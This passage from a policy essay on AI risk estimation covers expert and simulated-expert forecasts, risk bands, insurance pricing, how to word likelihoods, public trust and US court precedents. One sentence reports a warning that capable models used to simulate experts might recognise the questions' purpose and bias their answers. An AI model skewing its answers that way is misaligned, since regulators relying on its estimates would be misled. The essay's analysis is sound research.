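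SaferAI also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario, so we can compare their estimates with those of the human experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates makes this gap much larger, since two factors that are each 70% lower give a total about one-eleventh as large. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated one. If the same pattern holds for the other eight scenarios, their results are too low.

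The human estimates are not a firm standard either. Their mean lay above the middle half of the distribution, which suggests that a few very high estimates contributed much of it. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. There were only nine experts, so each supplies a ninth of the draws.

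The humans also disagreed more about quantities as the hypothetical AI became more capable, and their combined distribution stretched to more extreme values. The simulated experts showed no such pattern and sometimes predicted less harm from a model that could solve harder tasks. This is a serious weakness in a forecasting tool, because regulators most need a range that reflects the real uncertainty for models that don't exist yet.

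The study leaves out how defenders would react, on the grounds that attackers usually adopt new tools faster. It also assumes that every attacker makes full use of AI and that safeguards don't stop them. In the earlier example, if only half the attackers could get unrestricted access, the added loss would be roughly $61 million instead of $121 million. These assumptions raise the estimates and the simulated experts' caution lowers them, but nobody knows which effect is larger.

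Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet, but they think the results can help show which risks deserve attention first. That use also requires some care, because in two of the nine scenarios the direction of the effect may be an artifact of the calculation.

### Broad bands instead of exact figures

Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) adapted probabilistic risk assessment, the nuclear industry's method, to AI. In 1975 the US nuclear regulator's Reactor Safety Study used it to estimate the chance of a severe accident, working backwards from the accident to the failures that could cause it and forwards from each failure to its possible consequences. The method works for reactors because engineers can list the parts and learn how often each one fails. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways people might use a general-purpose AI model. One response to this uncertainty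 is to stop giving exact figures.

Wisakanto and colleagues go through a system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it has access to and the areas of life it could affect, instead of starting from familiar attacks. They ask what could go wrong both if the system is good at something and if it is bad at it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, consider this a robust foundation for other kinds of risk model. Murray and colleagues caution that it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, maps the steps from hazard to harm without quantifying them.

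To estimate likelihood, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest a shorter chain than SaferAI's:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

If the three values are 90%, 10% and 1%, multiplying them gives 0.09%. The assessor places this figure in a band that covers one or more orders of magnitude, rather than reporting it directly. The assessor then combines that band with a severity band, from marginal to globally catastrophic, to get one of ten risk levels.

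Bands suit the precision of the evidence. In the ransomware example with independent errors, the range ran from $45 million to $726 million, so "between $100 million and $1 billion" conveys nearly as much as "$181 million" and is less likely to mislead. But bands measure marginal risk poorly. With tenfold bands, a model that tripled losses from $60 million to $181 million would move up a band, while one that tripled them from $20 million to $60 million would not. Two successive models could even triple losses from $11 million to $33 million and then to $99 million without leaving the original band. A regulator who uses bands to set priorities still needs the ratio or difference between losses with and without a particular model to judge its release.

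### Pricing AI disasters as insurers price terrorism

A risk model covers only the scenarios somebody has put into it. *Dark Speculation* proposes a standing process for adding more. One group writes detailed accounts of disasters that have never happened. A separate group of underwriters, who price risks for insurance companies, estimates how often each disaster might happen and how much it would cost. An agency publishes the results and commissions the next account.

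The expected yearly loss is then frequency times severity. This is SaferAI's equation with the first three factors merged, since actors × attempts × probability of success gives the number of successful attacks a year. A disaster that has never happened, but has a 1% yearly chance and would cost $100 billion, adds $1 billion a year to expected losses, which an analyst who counts only past disasters would leave out.

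Keeping the two groups apart is a sensible precaution because people who have spent weeks on a story may come to believe it. Each added detail also makes the story more convincing, even though it makes the exact events described less likely.

The US Treasury already runs part of such a process for terrorism. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) argues that the government should do the same for AI. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack to insurers and asks what it would cost them. All but the smallest insurers have had to answer since 2017, and at least 90% do. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider with malware. The Treasury gives the exact coordinates so that each insurer can work out which of its customers are affected. Estimated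 losses in an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, were more than $240 billion. The programme costs between $4 million and $7 million a year.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an AI disaster could be far larger than these scenarios and could set off other disasters around the world, but they argue that much of the damage would still be of a kind insurers know. This seems right, because a blackout costs about the same whether or not the attackers used AI. Insurers could therefore estimate harm per success, the last factor in SaferAI's equation, better than a panel of hackers could.

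The other three factors are harder to estimate. *Dark Speculation* notes that the Treasury asks mainly about losses, so the existing exercise provides little experience of estimating how often such attacks happen. Even the loss estimates can't be checked until a similar disaster occurs. The proposal treats the underwriters' errors as averaging out to zero, which would make the estimate less precise but not biased. But the insurers all work from the same assumptions, including one in 2026 that the cloud provider would be working again within a week. If that is too optimistic, it will push all their loss estimates down, and averaging hundreds of them won't correct the error.

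Carpenter and colleagues also point out that people thought terrorism was uninsurable in the autumn of 2001, and that a thriving market now exists. That market depends on the federal government to pay most of the losses above a certain size, so its success doesn't show that insurers can price the worst attacks. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, insurers lack the data on frequency and severity that they need to price AI risk, and are writing exclusions for AI into their policies. The Treasury's exercise would still be worth copying at that price, because it would produce loss estimates and uncover scenarios that nobody had considered.

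### Validating a risk model

Insurers can check a flood model against flood records, but no such records exist for AI catastrophes. Jackson and colleagues point out that the outcomes that could validate a risk model are the ones the model is meant to help prevent. Their paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, and its list of problems comes partly from people who build these models, including Murray, a co-author.

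When data are sparse, a small change in an assumption can greatly change a model's result. Most models also treat their factors as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling these links requires many more estimates, since five factors have ten pairs and ten factors have 45. Participants in the workshop doubted that the available data justify very detailed models, which can give a false sense of accuracy. The baseline will also become harder to estimate as criminals adopt AI, because there may soon be few attacks without AI left to study.

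Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current estimates are effectively lower bounds on the total risk, because any model includes only some of the possible scenarios. A lower bound can help compare defences, but it can't show that the risk is below a legal limit. SaferAI's figures may not even be reliable lower bounds, since SaferAI assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to AI and defenders don't respond.

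Simulating experts is also circular, because an AI model is estimating how dangerous AI models are. SaferAI's study used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate the experts and used the same model's Cybench score to represent the best AI of the time. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable models might recognise what the questions are for and bias their answers.

A trial can test one factor in a risk model, as the Active Site trial did for laboratory work. The median forecast for novices with AI was about five times too high. If a risk model had used that forecast, correcting it would have cut the model's total to about a fifth, with everything else unchanged.

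However, a successful check on one factor still leaves most of the uncertainty in the total. In the ransomware example, a perfect trial that removed all the uncertainty about one of the four factors would shrink the range only from $45–726 million to $55–603 million. Murray and colleagues found that all four factors in the cyber models contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so checking one of them would also have a limited effect.

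Researchers can test a risk model by publishing its predictions in advance. One of SaferAI's models predicts that once AI can solve every task in BountyBench, ransomware attacks per criminal group will rise substantially, enough for security firms to notice. If no rise appears, the model probably needs revision. A rise would be weaker evidence for the model, since many other things could cause one.

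Jackson and colleagues also recommend running several models with different structures side by side. One model might estimate the yearly loss at $100 million and another at $1 billion, but if both predict that better network security would prevent more of the loss than faster backups would, a regulator could act on that. The agreement is weaker evidence if both models rely on the same experts or benchmarks.

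The best argument for using numbers before anyone has validated them is that they show where experts disagree. Suppose one expert expects the ransomware in the example to cost $181 million a year and another expects $1.8 billion. If they gave only the totals, or said that the risk was "significant" and "severe", they could argue indefinitely. The factors might look like this:

| | First expert | Second expert |
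|---|---|---|
| Groups | 120 | 600 |
| Attempts per group | 6 | 12 |
| Probability of success | 21% | 21% |
| Harm per success | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |
| Yearly loss | $181 million | $1.8 billion |

The two agree completely about what AI does for an attacker once an attack begins. They disagree about how many criminals there will be and how active they will be. Another benchmark or laboratory trial would not settle that, but police records and security firms' data might. A regulator can see where the two disagree from the table, even if all eight estimates are poor, but not from an average of the two totals.

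## Reporting the estimate to decision-makers

Anyone who reports a risk estimate to officials has to decide how much supporting detail to include. Leaving most of it out is tempting because officials have little time and a single number is easy to remember and quote.

The economist Charles Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for precise conclusions that the evidence is too weak to support. One of his examples comes from the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of proposed laws for the US Congress. In March 2010 the office estimated that health-care reform would cut federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. It gave no range, although nobody could know how patients, employers and insurers would respond. Manski also describes "dueling certitudes", in which two analysts start from different strong assumptions, reach contradictory answers, and each present their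 own as fact.

Manski recommends reporting the range of answers that credible assumptions allow, then showing how much each stronger assumption narrows it. For the two experts who disagreed about ransomware, the report would give a yearly loss of between $181 million and $1.8 billion and explain that most of the gap comes from the assumed number of criminal groups. A narrower range would depend on an assumption about criminals that the official reading the report had not seen, although the official may find the wide range unhelpful.

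### What the report should contain

Intelligence analysts and climate scientists have been reporting uncertain judgments to governments for decades, and both have written rules for it. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) apply to all US intelligence agencies, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out the rules for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Adapted to the added risk from an AI system, their advice suggests that a report should contain six things:

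1. The question and the baseline: which harm, how large, between which dates, and compared with what.
2. A central estimate with a range, and what the range covers.
3. The strength of the evidence, rated separately from the probability.
4. Who disagrees with the estimate, and why.
5. The assumptions that drive the result, and what follows if they are wrong.
6. What would change the estimate, and how it differs from the last one.

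Writers often give a range without explaining what it covers. Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters, and the middle half of the estimates for the risk of a large human-caused outbreak ran from 0.005% to 1%. A reader who mistakes this for a 90% range will think that almost nobody expected a risk above 1%, when about a quarter of the forecasters did. Mastrandrea and colleagues also ask for information about the extremes, because unlikely outcomes with severe consequences can matter most to a decision.

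An assumption is easier to judge if the report shows how the estimate would change if the assumption were wrong. For example, the estimated loss of $181 million is based on the assumption that there are 120 criminal groups. With 600 groups and everything else the same, the loss would be $907 million. ODNI asks analysts to do this for any assumption that an argument depends on or that fills an important gap in the information.

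ODNI also tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments in order to reduce their chance of being wrong. This matters because a writer could satisfy most of the list with a report so full of caveats that no later event could contradict it. The official would then have to guess the probability, probably with less knowledge than the writer.

### Words for likelihood

Many government bodies report probabilities in words. According to the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), analysts avoid figures such as 55% because readers may think them more precise than they are. Most intelligence judgments don't come from quantitative data. Analysts instead use the Probability Yardstick, a standard set of terms that each stand for a range of probabilities. US intelligence agencies and the IPCC have similar scales.

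| UK intelligence | US intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance: up to 5% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Realistic possibility: 40–50% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Likely: 55–75% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely: 66–100% |
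| Highly likely: 80–90% | Very likely: 80–95% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain: 95% or more | Almost certain: 95–99% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

The same word can mean different things on different probability scales. A US intelligence analyst would call an event with an 85% chance "very likely", while a climate scientist would call it only "likely". "Unlikely" can describe an event with a 40% chance in a US report but not in a British one. The British and American AI institutes publish some of their assessments jointly, so they would have to agree on a scale before using such words in them.

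A more serious problem for AI risk is that these scales barely distinguish between low probabilities. Suppose a new system raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%. A British analyst would call both a "remote chance", so the report would read the same before and after the system's release. The US scale starts at 1%, so it has no term for the lower figure. Only the IPCC's terms would change, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "very unlikely", which could also mean 9%. Most of the estimates of AI catastrophe discussed so far are below 5%, so a regulator needs numbers for them. Words are better suited to more likely events, such as a model passing a certain test by next year.

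Readers also don't interpret the words as the scales define them. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reviews experiments in which people translated the IPCC's terms into numbers. Their answers varied widely and often didn't match the official ranges, and some people put the terms in the wrong order. Showing people the official table helped only slightly. They also tended to read high probabilities as lower than the writer meant and low ones as higher. Reading a 1% risk as 10% is a much larger error for policy than reading 60% as 55%.

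Even the people who write IPCC reports have trouble with the terms for likelihood and confidence. In 2018, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues asked experts working on the reports what range of probabilities they would give to "likely" and "very unlikely", each paired with either high or medium confidence (*Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, 2022).

| Phrase | Answers within the official range |
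|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

The test was strict, so many of the errors may have been small. An answer of "60% to 90%" for "likely", for example, counted as wrong because the official range starts at 66%. But most of these experts said they knew the guidance, and a minister who sees the terms once a year is unlikely to do better.

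The simplest fix is to print the number next to the probability word, such as "unlikely", as Kause and colleagues recommend. But the word adds little once the number is there, and it may mislead when the risk is a rare catastrophe. It is probably better to pair "0.3%" with a frequency, such as "3 in 1,000 per year".

### Rating the evidence separately

An official also needs to know how good the evidence behind a probability is. British analysts therefore add a rating of high, moderate or low confidence, based on the information they had, how rigorously they analysed it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They also briefly explain where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where possible, how to reduce it. This explanation is probably more useful than the rating, because an official can act on "nobody has tested this with trained biologists" but not on "low confidence".

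The climate panel's authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high. They combine the two ratings into one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. If scientists understand the underlying processes poorly, the authors should report only the two ratings, without a confidence level. They can give a probability without stating their confidence in it only if that confidence is high or very high.

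Under these rules, anyone reporting a 1.5% risk of an AI-enabled epidemic would have to label the finding, probably as "limited evidence, low agreement". It seems better for a regulator to print the number with the label than to leave the number out, because omitting it would hide the judgment behind the decision without improving that judgment.

Keeping likelihood and confidence apart has been difficult in practice. In a paper completed in 2019, researchers at the National Intelligence University (2024) reviewed how US agencies had used confidence levels. Agencies had defined the levels differently, analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default, and sentences containing both a likelihood and a confidence level had confused senior officials. ODNI banned such sentences in 2015, but the researchers found that the confusion continued. They argued that it was time to think seriously about refining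 or replacing confidence levels, though they wanted more study first.

One problem is that the two ratings aren't independent. The researchers give the example of an analyst who writes that Sylvania will almost certainly invade Freedonia tomorrow, then adds that confidence in this judgment is low. That makes no sense, because someone with poor evidence shouldn't be almost certain.

An estimated 0.3% chance of an epidemic can warrant low confidence, even though it implies a 99.7% chance that there won't be one, because the estimate combines a baseline risk with the risk that AI adds. History supports a low baseline fairly well, since epidemics that people are known to have caused are very rare. The evidence about how much AI adds is much weaker. A report should rate confidence in the baseline and the addition separately, because a single confidence level for the total would describe neither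 well.

Mastrandrea and colleagues similarly recommend rating the cause and the effect separately in conditional findings. In the 2025 biorisk study, the cause was that AI would match a leading team of virologists on a test. The evidence for that is now robust, because testers have observed it. The effect was a rise in the risk of an epidemic, and the evidence for that is still limited. If a report gave the whole finding "medium confidence", a reader might think that the test result was in doubt or that the rise in risk was fairly well established.

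Confidence ratings can also change how people read the probability. When Kause and colleagues attached "medium confidence" to a term, the experts' ranges moved towards 50%, so a "very unlikely" event seemed more probable when the evidence was rated as weaker. A regulator who rated the evidence honestly in a report on AI might therefore alarm readers more than one who overstated its strength, which is another reason to print the probability as a number.

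### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Officials sometimes leave out uncertainty because they think reporting it will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. Participants read short texts on topics such as unemployment, migration and climate change. Some saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

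| Effect compared with the number alone | Adding a range | Adding a vague sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the people who produced it | −0.03 | −0.21 |

These figures pool the four experiments and are in standard deviations, so 0.15 is a small effect and 0.55 a moderate one. The range had no clear effect on trust in the source. In another experiment, on the BBC News website, 1,531 readers saw different versions of an article on unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to a rate of 3.9% made readers see the figure as less certain, but did not significantly change their trust in the number or the statisticians.

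Participants trusted the number somewhat less when they saw a range without a central estimate, but not significantly less when they saw both. They barely noticed words such as "estimated" or "around", so writers can't rely on those words to convey that a figure is uncertain.

All of this work concerned facts about the past and present. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) extended it to the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding the range, 10% to 34%, lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a vague sentence lowered it by 0.26 points.

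Kerr and colleagues then ran a second study with 2,309 people in the UK, half of whom read a projection of about 591 deaths a day in the coming week, with a range from 371 to 1,081. The range had no significant effect on trust, whether the figures were about the present or the future. The vague sentence again reduced trust in the number.

However, Kerr and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people expressed less trust in scientists after seeing a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews studies in which between 25% and 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% saw them as a sign of the opposite. The average effect can therefore be close to zero even when people react in opposite ways. In trials described in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty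 for Adults’ Understanding*, a margin of error reduced trust in one version shown to Norwegians, but had no clear effect on Americans.

The ranges in these experiments were also much narrower than those for AI risk. The widest, for a fall in unemployment, ran from 17,000 to 215,000, a factor of 13. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the 75th percentile of the forecasters' answers was 200 times the 25th. Nobody knows whether people would trust an agency that published a range that wide. Van der Bles and colleagues found that doubling or halving a range didn't change how uncertain the number seemed to readers, probably because they had nothing to compare it with. A report on AI should therefore explain the width in words, for instance by saying that the highest quarter of the forecasters' answers were at least 200 times as high as those in the lowest quarter.

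Disagreement among experts seems to reduce trust more than a range does. Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, review studies in which people trusted scientists less after reading conflicting research about red meat and cancer. They suggest that health officials present a united front when experts genuinely agree. Experts disagree about AI risk, so a regulator who follows the six-item list and reports the disagreement should expect to lose some trust.

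Leaving out the uncertainty may damage trust more in the long run. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) showed people an announcement that either stated with certainty how well a vaccine worked or gave a range and an explanation. The participants then learned that the vaccine worked less well than they had read. Trust in the government's representative generally fell, but less among those who had seen the uncertain version. This is probably the most relevant of the trust experiments, because estimates of AI risk are very likely to change. However, all of the experiments tested members of the public, and a minister or a judge may react differently.

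### Belief and Plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) argues that a probability is the wrong way to report what experts think about AI catastrophes, because most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance rather than chance. Lohn proposes two additional numbers: belief, which is the strength of the evidence that something will happen, and plausibility, which is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

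Imagine a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces. One has a star, two are blank, and the other three are unknown. You can ask three different questions about the next roll:

- How strong is the evidence for a star? Only one face in six definitely has one, so Belief is 1/6.
- How plausible is a star? Two faces are definitely blank, but the other four could all have stars, so Plausibility is 4/6.
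- How probable is a star? One of the three faces you have seen has a star, so a reasonable estimate is 1/3.

If you turned the die over and saw the other three faces, all three answers would become the same number, so the gap between Belief and Plausibility measures how much you don't know.

An expert's view of an AI catastrophe can take the same form, as three shares that add up to one: the evidence for it (C), the evidence against it (N), and the unknown part (I). For the die, these are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Lohn calculates the probability from the known parts alone:

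p = C / (C + N)

Two very different experts can then give the same probability.

| | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| For | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Against | 0.75 | 0.003 |
| Unknown | 0 | 0.996 |
| Belief | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Plausibility | 0.25 | 0.997 |
| Probability | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Two experts each estimate a 25% chance of catastrophe. The first knows everything relevant. The second has almost no evidence, and the little there is favors no catastrophe by three to one. An official who hears only "25%" from both would reasonably treat them alike.

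New evidence could change the two experts' probabilities by very different amounts. Suppose it leads each expert to move 0.001 into the share in favour, the first from the share against and the second from the unknown share. The first expert's probability rises from 25% to 25.1%, and the second's rises to 0.002/0.005, or 40%. This is the strongest argument for reporting all three shares, since an official can see from them how easily the probability could change.

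Lohn also uses these shares to examine disagreements. In one study, a group of sceptics put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. Both could have the same Belief of 0.0005, if the sceptics had [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group had [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then disagree only about how much evidence there is against a catastrophe. Nobody had asked the groups for their shares, but Lohn acknowledges that the reasons they gave suggest a wider disagreement. The concerned group pointed to cases in which more intelligent species had wiped out less intelligent ones, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow, so they probably disagreed about the evidence for a catastrophe as well as the evidence against it.

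An obvious objection is that a decision still requires some weighting of the unknown part. Suppose a government can spend $10 billion on a defence that would prevent $100 billion of damage from a catastrophe. On expected costs, this is worthwhile if the probability is above 10%. The first expert's figures support the purchase. The second expert's figures are compatible with any probability from 0.1% to 99.7%, so the answer depends on what the government does with the unknown 0.996:

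| Treatment of the unknown part | Probability | Buy the defence? |
|---|---|---|
| Count all of it against | 0.1% | No |
| Divide it in the same proportion as the known part | 25% | Yes |
| Divide it equally | 49.9% | Yes |
| Count all of it in favour | 99.7% | Yes |

Lohn's formula is one of these weightings, because it gives the same answer as dividing the unknown part in proportion to the known part. A government that refuses to choose a weighting still has to decide whether to buy the defence, and either decision implies a weighting.

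Using Plausibility alone would not solve this. Almost all catastrophes that nobody has studied have a Plausibility close to 1, so a government that acted on Plausibility would have to defend against all of these, starting with those it knew least about. Lohn writes that high Plausibility figures may motivate more aggressive policy, but that would be a mistake if a figure were high only because nobody had looked for evidence against the catastrophe.

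When several experts' views are combined, the result also depends on the rule used and on how much of each view is ignorance. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If the rest of each expert's view is ignorance, the standard rules give a combined Belief of 32%. If the rest is evidence against a catastrophe, one rule gives 4.2% and another gives 3%. The rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence, but AI experts have mostly read the same papers. Lohn suggests a different method for that case. Lohn calls the varied results an important shortcoming, and they are a good reason to report each expert's shares separately.

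Lohn doesn't claim that people can estimate these shares more accurately than probabilities. Officials should keep asking for a probability, but they should also ask how strong the evidence for the outcome is and how strong the evidence against it is. Asking these two questions takes almost no effort. The answers are likely to be useful even if the expert gives them in words, and they can go in a report under the third item on the list above.

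### Rewriting one sentence

Ministers receive estimates in sentences like "AI raises pandemic risk fivefold," which comes from the 2025 biorisk study and has four common faults.

| Fault | What the reader doesn't learn |
|---|---|
| A ratio without its base | The risk rose from 0.3% to 1.5%. A rise from 6% to 30% would also be fivefold. |
| A median without the spread | Forecasters disagree about this risk by a factor of hundreds. |
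| A conditional forecast reported as a prediction | The experts gave the higher figure on the assumption that AI would match a leading team of virologists on a test. |
| An old estimate reported as current | AI has since matched them, and a later panel did not give the higher figure. |

The word "raises" is also too strong, because a conditional forecast doesn't show that AI would cause the increase. An honest version might take five sentences:

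In a 2025 study, the median expert estimated a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, or 1.5% if AI matched a leading team of virologists on a written test by early 2026. AI did so by April 2025, but 77 forecasters who later answered a slightly broader question still gave a median of 0.3%, with the middle half of their answers between 0.005% and 1%. The median fell to 0.2% when most of them answered again after learning the result of a laboratory trial. The evidence is limited because nobody has observed an AI-assisted epidemic and the trial was too small to show whether AI helped novices. Agreement is low because specialists dispute whether better written advice can make up for a lack of practical skill. The fivefold difference between the first two estimates depends on the assumption that a high test score reflects an ability to help with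 real attacks, and it does not measure how much risk a restriction on any particular model would remove. If a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the same forecasters would expect a risk of about 0.7%.

The brief is about forty times as long as the original and less dramatic, and some readers will find it evasive. But an official who reads it can see that the latest estimate is lower than the one in circulation and that another trial would be worth funding.

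Many officials will read only the first sentence, which here gives the older and more alarming figures. That order suits a reader who has already heard the fivefold claim and wants to know where it came from. For anyone else, it is better to follow ODNI's advice and put the main message first. If there is room for only one sentence, it could be: "Forecasters most recently put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at about 0.2%, and there is little evidence of how much of that risk comes from AI."

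## What the law accepts as a basis for acting on a forecast

An official who restricts an AI model because of a forecast may have to defend the decision in court. Judges usually ask whether the statute lets the official act on that kind of risk and whether the official gave adequate reasons, not whether the forecast is right. American courts worked out most of their approach between 1976 and 1983, in disputes over leaded gasoline, a workplace chemical and nuclear waste. In each case the court was interpreting a particular statute, so the decisions don't settle what a future AI regulator could do, but they are the best guide to how judges would treat one.

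### Significant risk: the Benzene case

In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lowered the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Studies had linked benzene to leukaemia, but in people who breathed far more of it, such as Turkish shoemakers exposed to 150 to 650 parts per million. OSHA had little evidence about the risk at 10 parts per million, but its policy didn't require any. The policy was to presume that no dose of a carcinogen is safe unless someone proves otherwise, and to set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet.

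The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980. Four justices concluded that OSHA must first find that a workplace poses a significant risk and that a change in practices would reduce it. They said that "safe" did not mean free of risk, and that OSHA couldn't require industry to prove that a low dose was harmless. A fifth justice voted for the same result, reasoning that Congress had delegated the decision without enough guidance.

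Justice Stevens's opinion illustrated what "significant" might mean with two examples whose odds differ by a factor of a million. If a drink of chlorinated water had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a fatal cancer, the risk clearly would not be significant. If regularly inhaling gasoline vapour had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. Only three of the nine justices supported this part of the opinion, which also warned against treating the test as a "mathematical straitjacket".

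Estimates of AI risk fall between the two. The two biorisk estimates compared earlier were at least 1,200 and about 12,000 extra deaths a year worldwide. If the risk stayed constant over a 45-year working life, each person alive would have about a 1 in 150,000 chance of dying this way under the first estimate and a 1 in 15,000 chance under the second. Both are far below one in a thousand, although a single event would kill at least 100,000 people. Measuring risk per person makes a rare catastrophe look minor, so a statute on AI would need to make clear that the risk to the whole population counts.

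The same three justices thought OSHA had to show that a significant risk was "more likely than not". Under this standard, the harm itself can be very unlikely, as long as the regulator thinks it more likely than not that the risk exceeds whatever level counts as significant.

For a disputed forecast, that standard gives the median more weight than the mean. Suppose any yearly chance of an attack above 0.5% is significant. Only two of the five experts in the earlier example, whose median was 0.3%, gave estimates above that threshold, so a regulator who trusts them equally can't say that a significant risk is more likely than not. Yet their mean estimate, 2.3%, is more than four times the threshold. A regulator worried about a small chance of a very large risk would therefore want a statute that refers to expected harm.

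These justices were more lenient about evidence. OSHA didn't need anything close to scientific certainty, and it could use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. It could also require monitoring and medical tests at exposures below the legal limit, partly to check whether it had set the limit too high. The justices would thus accept a duty to gather information at exposure levels where OSHA had not justified a limit.

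### Acting before the harm: leaded gasoline

The D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976) is more encouraging for a regulator with a forecast. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger" public health. In 1973 the agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline in stages over five years, to an average of half a gram per gallon. Manufacturers argued that the agency had to prove actual harm, or at least probable harm.

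The court rejected both arguments by five votes to four. The majority held that something can endanger people without ever harming them, as when a hurricane threatens a town but misses it. It also held that danger depends on both probability and severity, so a smaller chance of a greater harm can justify action. *Precautionary Controls*, a commentary on the decision, treats the close vote as a sign of how hard it is for judges to review regulation of future risks.

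The evidence on lead had some of the same gaps as the evidence on AI. Nobody had yet lived a whole life with emissions at that level. Almost everyone breathed lead, so researchers couldn't find an unexposed group for comparison. People also took in lead from food and old paint. Experiments that would have settled the matter were unethical. The court concluded that a regulator who waits for certainty can often only react to harm. EPA could rely on trends and on "theoretical projections from imperfect data", but not on "hunches or wild guesses".

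A capability trend, a laboratory trial and a risk model with stated assumptions would probably count as projections from imperfect data. A panel's median forecast given without reasons looks more like a hunch, even if the panel is good at forecasting, because a judge would have no reasoning to examine, just as Narayanan and Kapoor's citizens would have none to dispute.

The manufacturers also made a marginal risk argument, that EPA had to show lead from cars was dangerous "in and of itself". The court replied that 30 micrograms of lead in a given amount of blood might be harmless, but another 30 from food would bring the total to 60, a definite threat. If regulators had to judge each source alone, they could never act on any of them. The judges compared judging sources this way to measuring the effect of the fifteenth pill in an overdose. The same reasoning would help a regulator facing a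 series of AI models, each only slightly more dangerous than the last.

But the Act did require EPA to make one comparison before prohibiting an additive outright. It had to find that the replacement would not be equally or more dangerous. This clause applied only to prohibitions, so EPA could reduce lead without making the finding. A similar clause in an AI statute would force a regulator to answer the objection that users will switch to another model.

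The amount of evidence the law required also depended on how disruptive the measure was. Another section of the Act required proof of an actual adverse effect before EPA could list a pollutant, and the court thought this reasonable because a listing triggered mandatory national standards. The court also discussed a 1975 case about a company that dumped asbestos-like waste into Lake Superior, which communities used for drinking water. The judges in that case found that the waste endangered health, although the medical theory that it caused cancer was acceptable but unproved. They gave the company a reasonable time to stop dumping because the risk was somewhat remote.

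Ethyl and Benzene can be reconciled because EPA had examined the evidence and found a significant risk, whereas OSHA had adopted a policy that made such a finding unnecessary. An AI regulator that banned every model above a certain size on the presumption that it was dangerous would repeat OSHA's mistake, unless the statute itself contained that presumption.

### Deference to predictions

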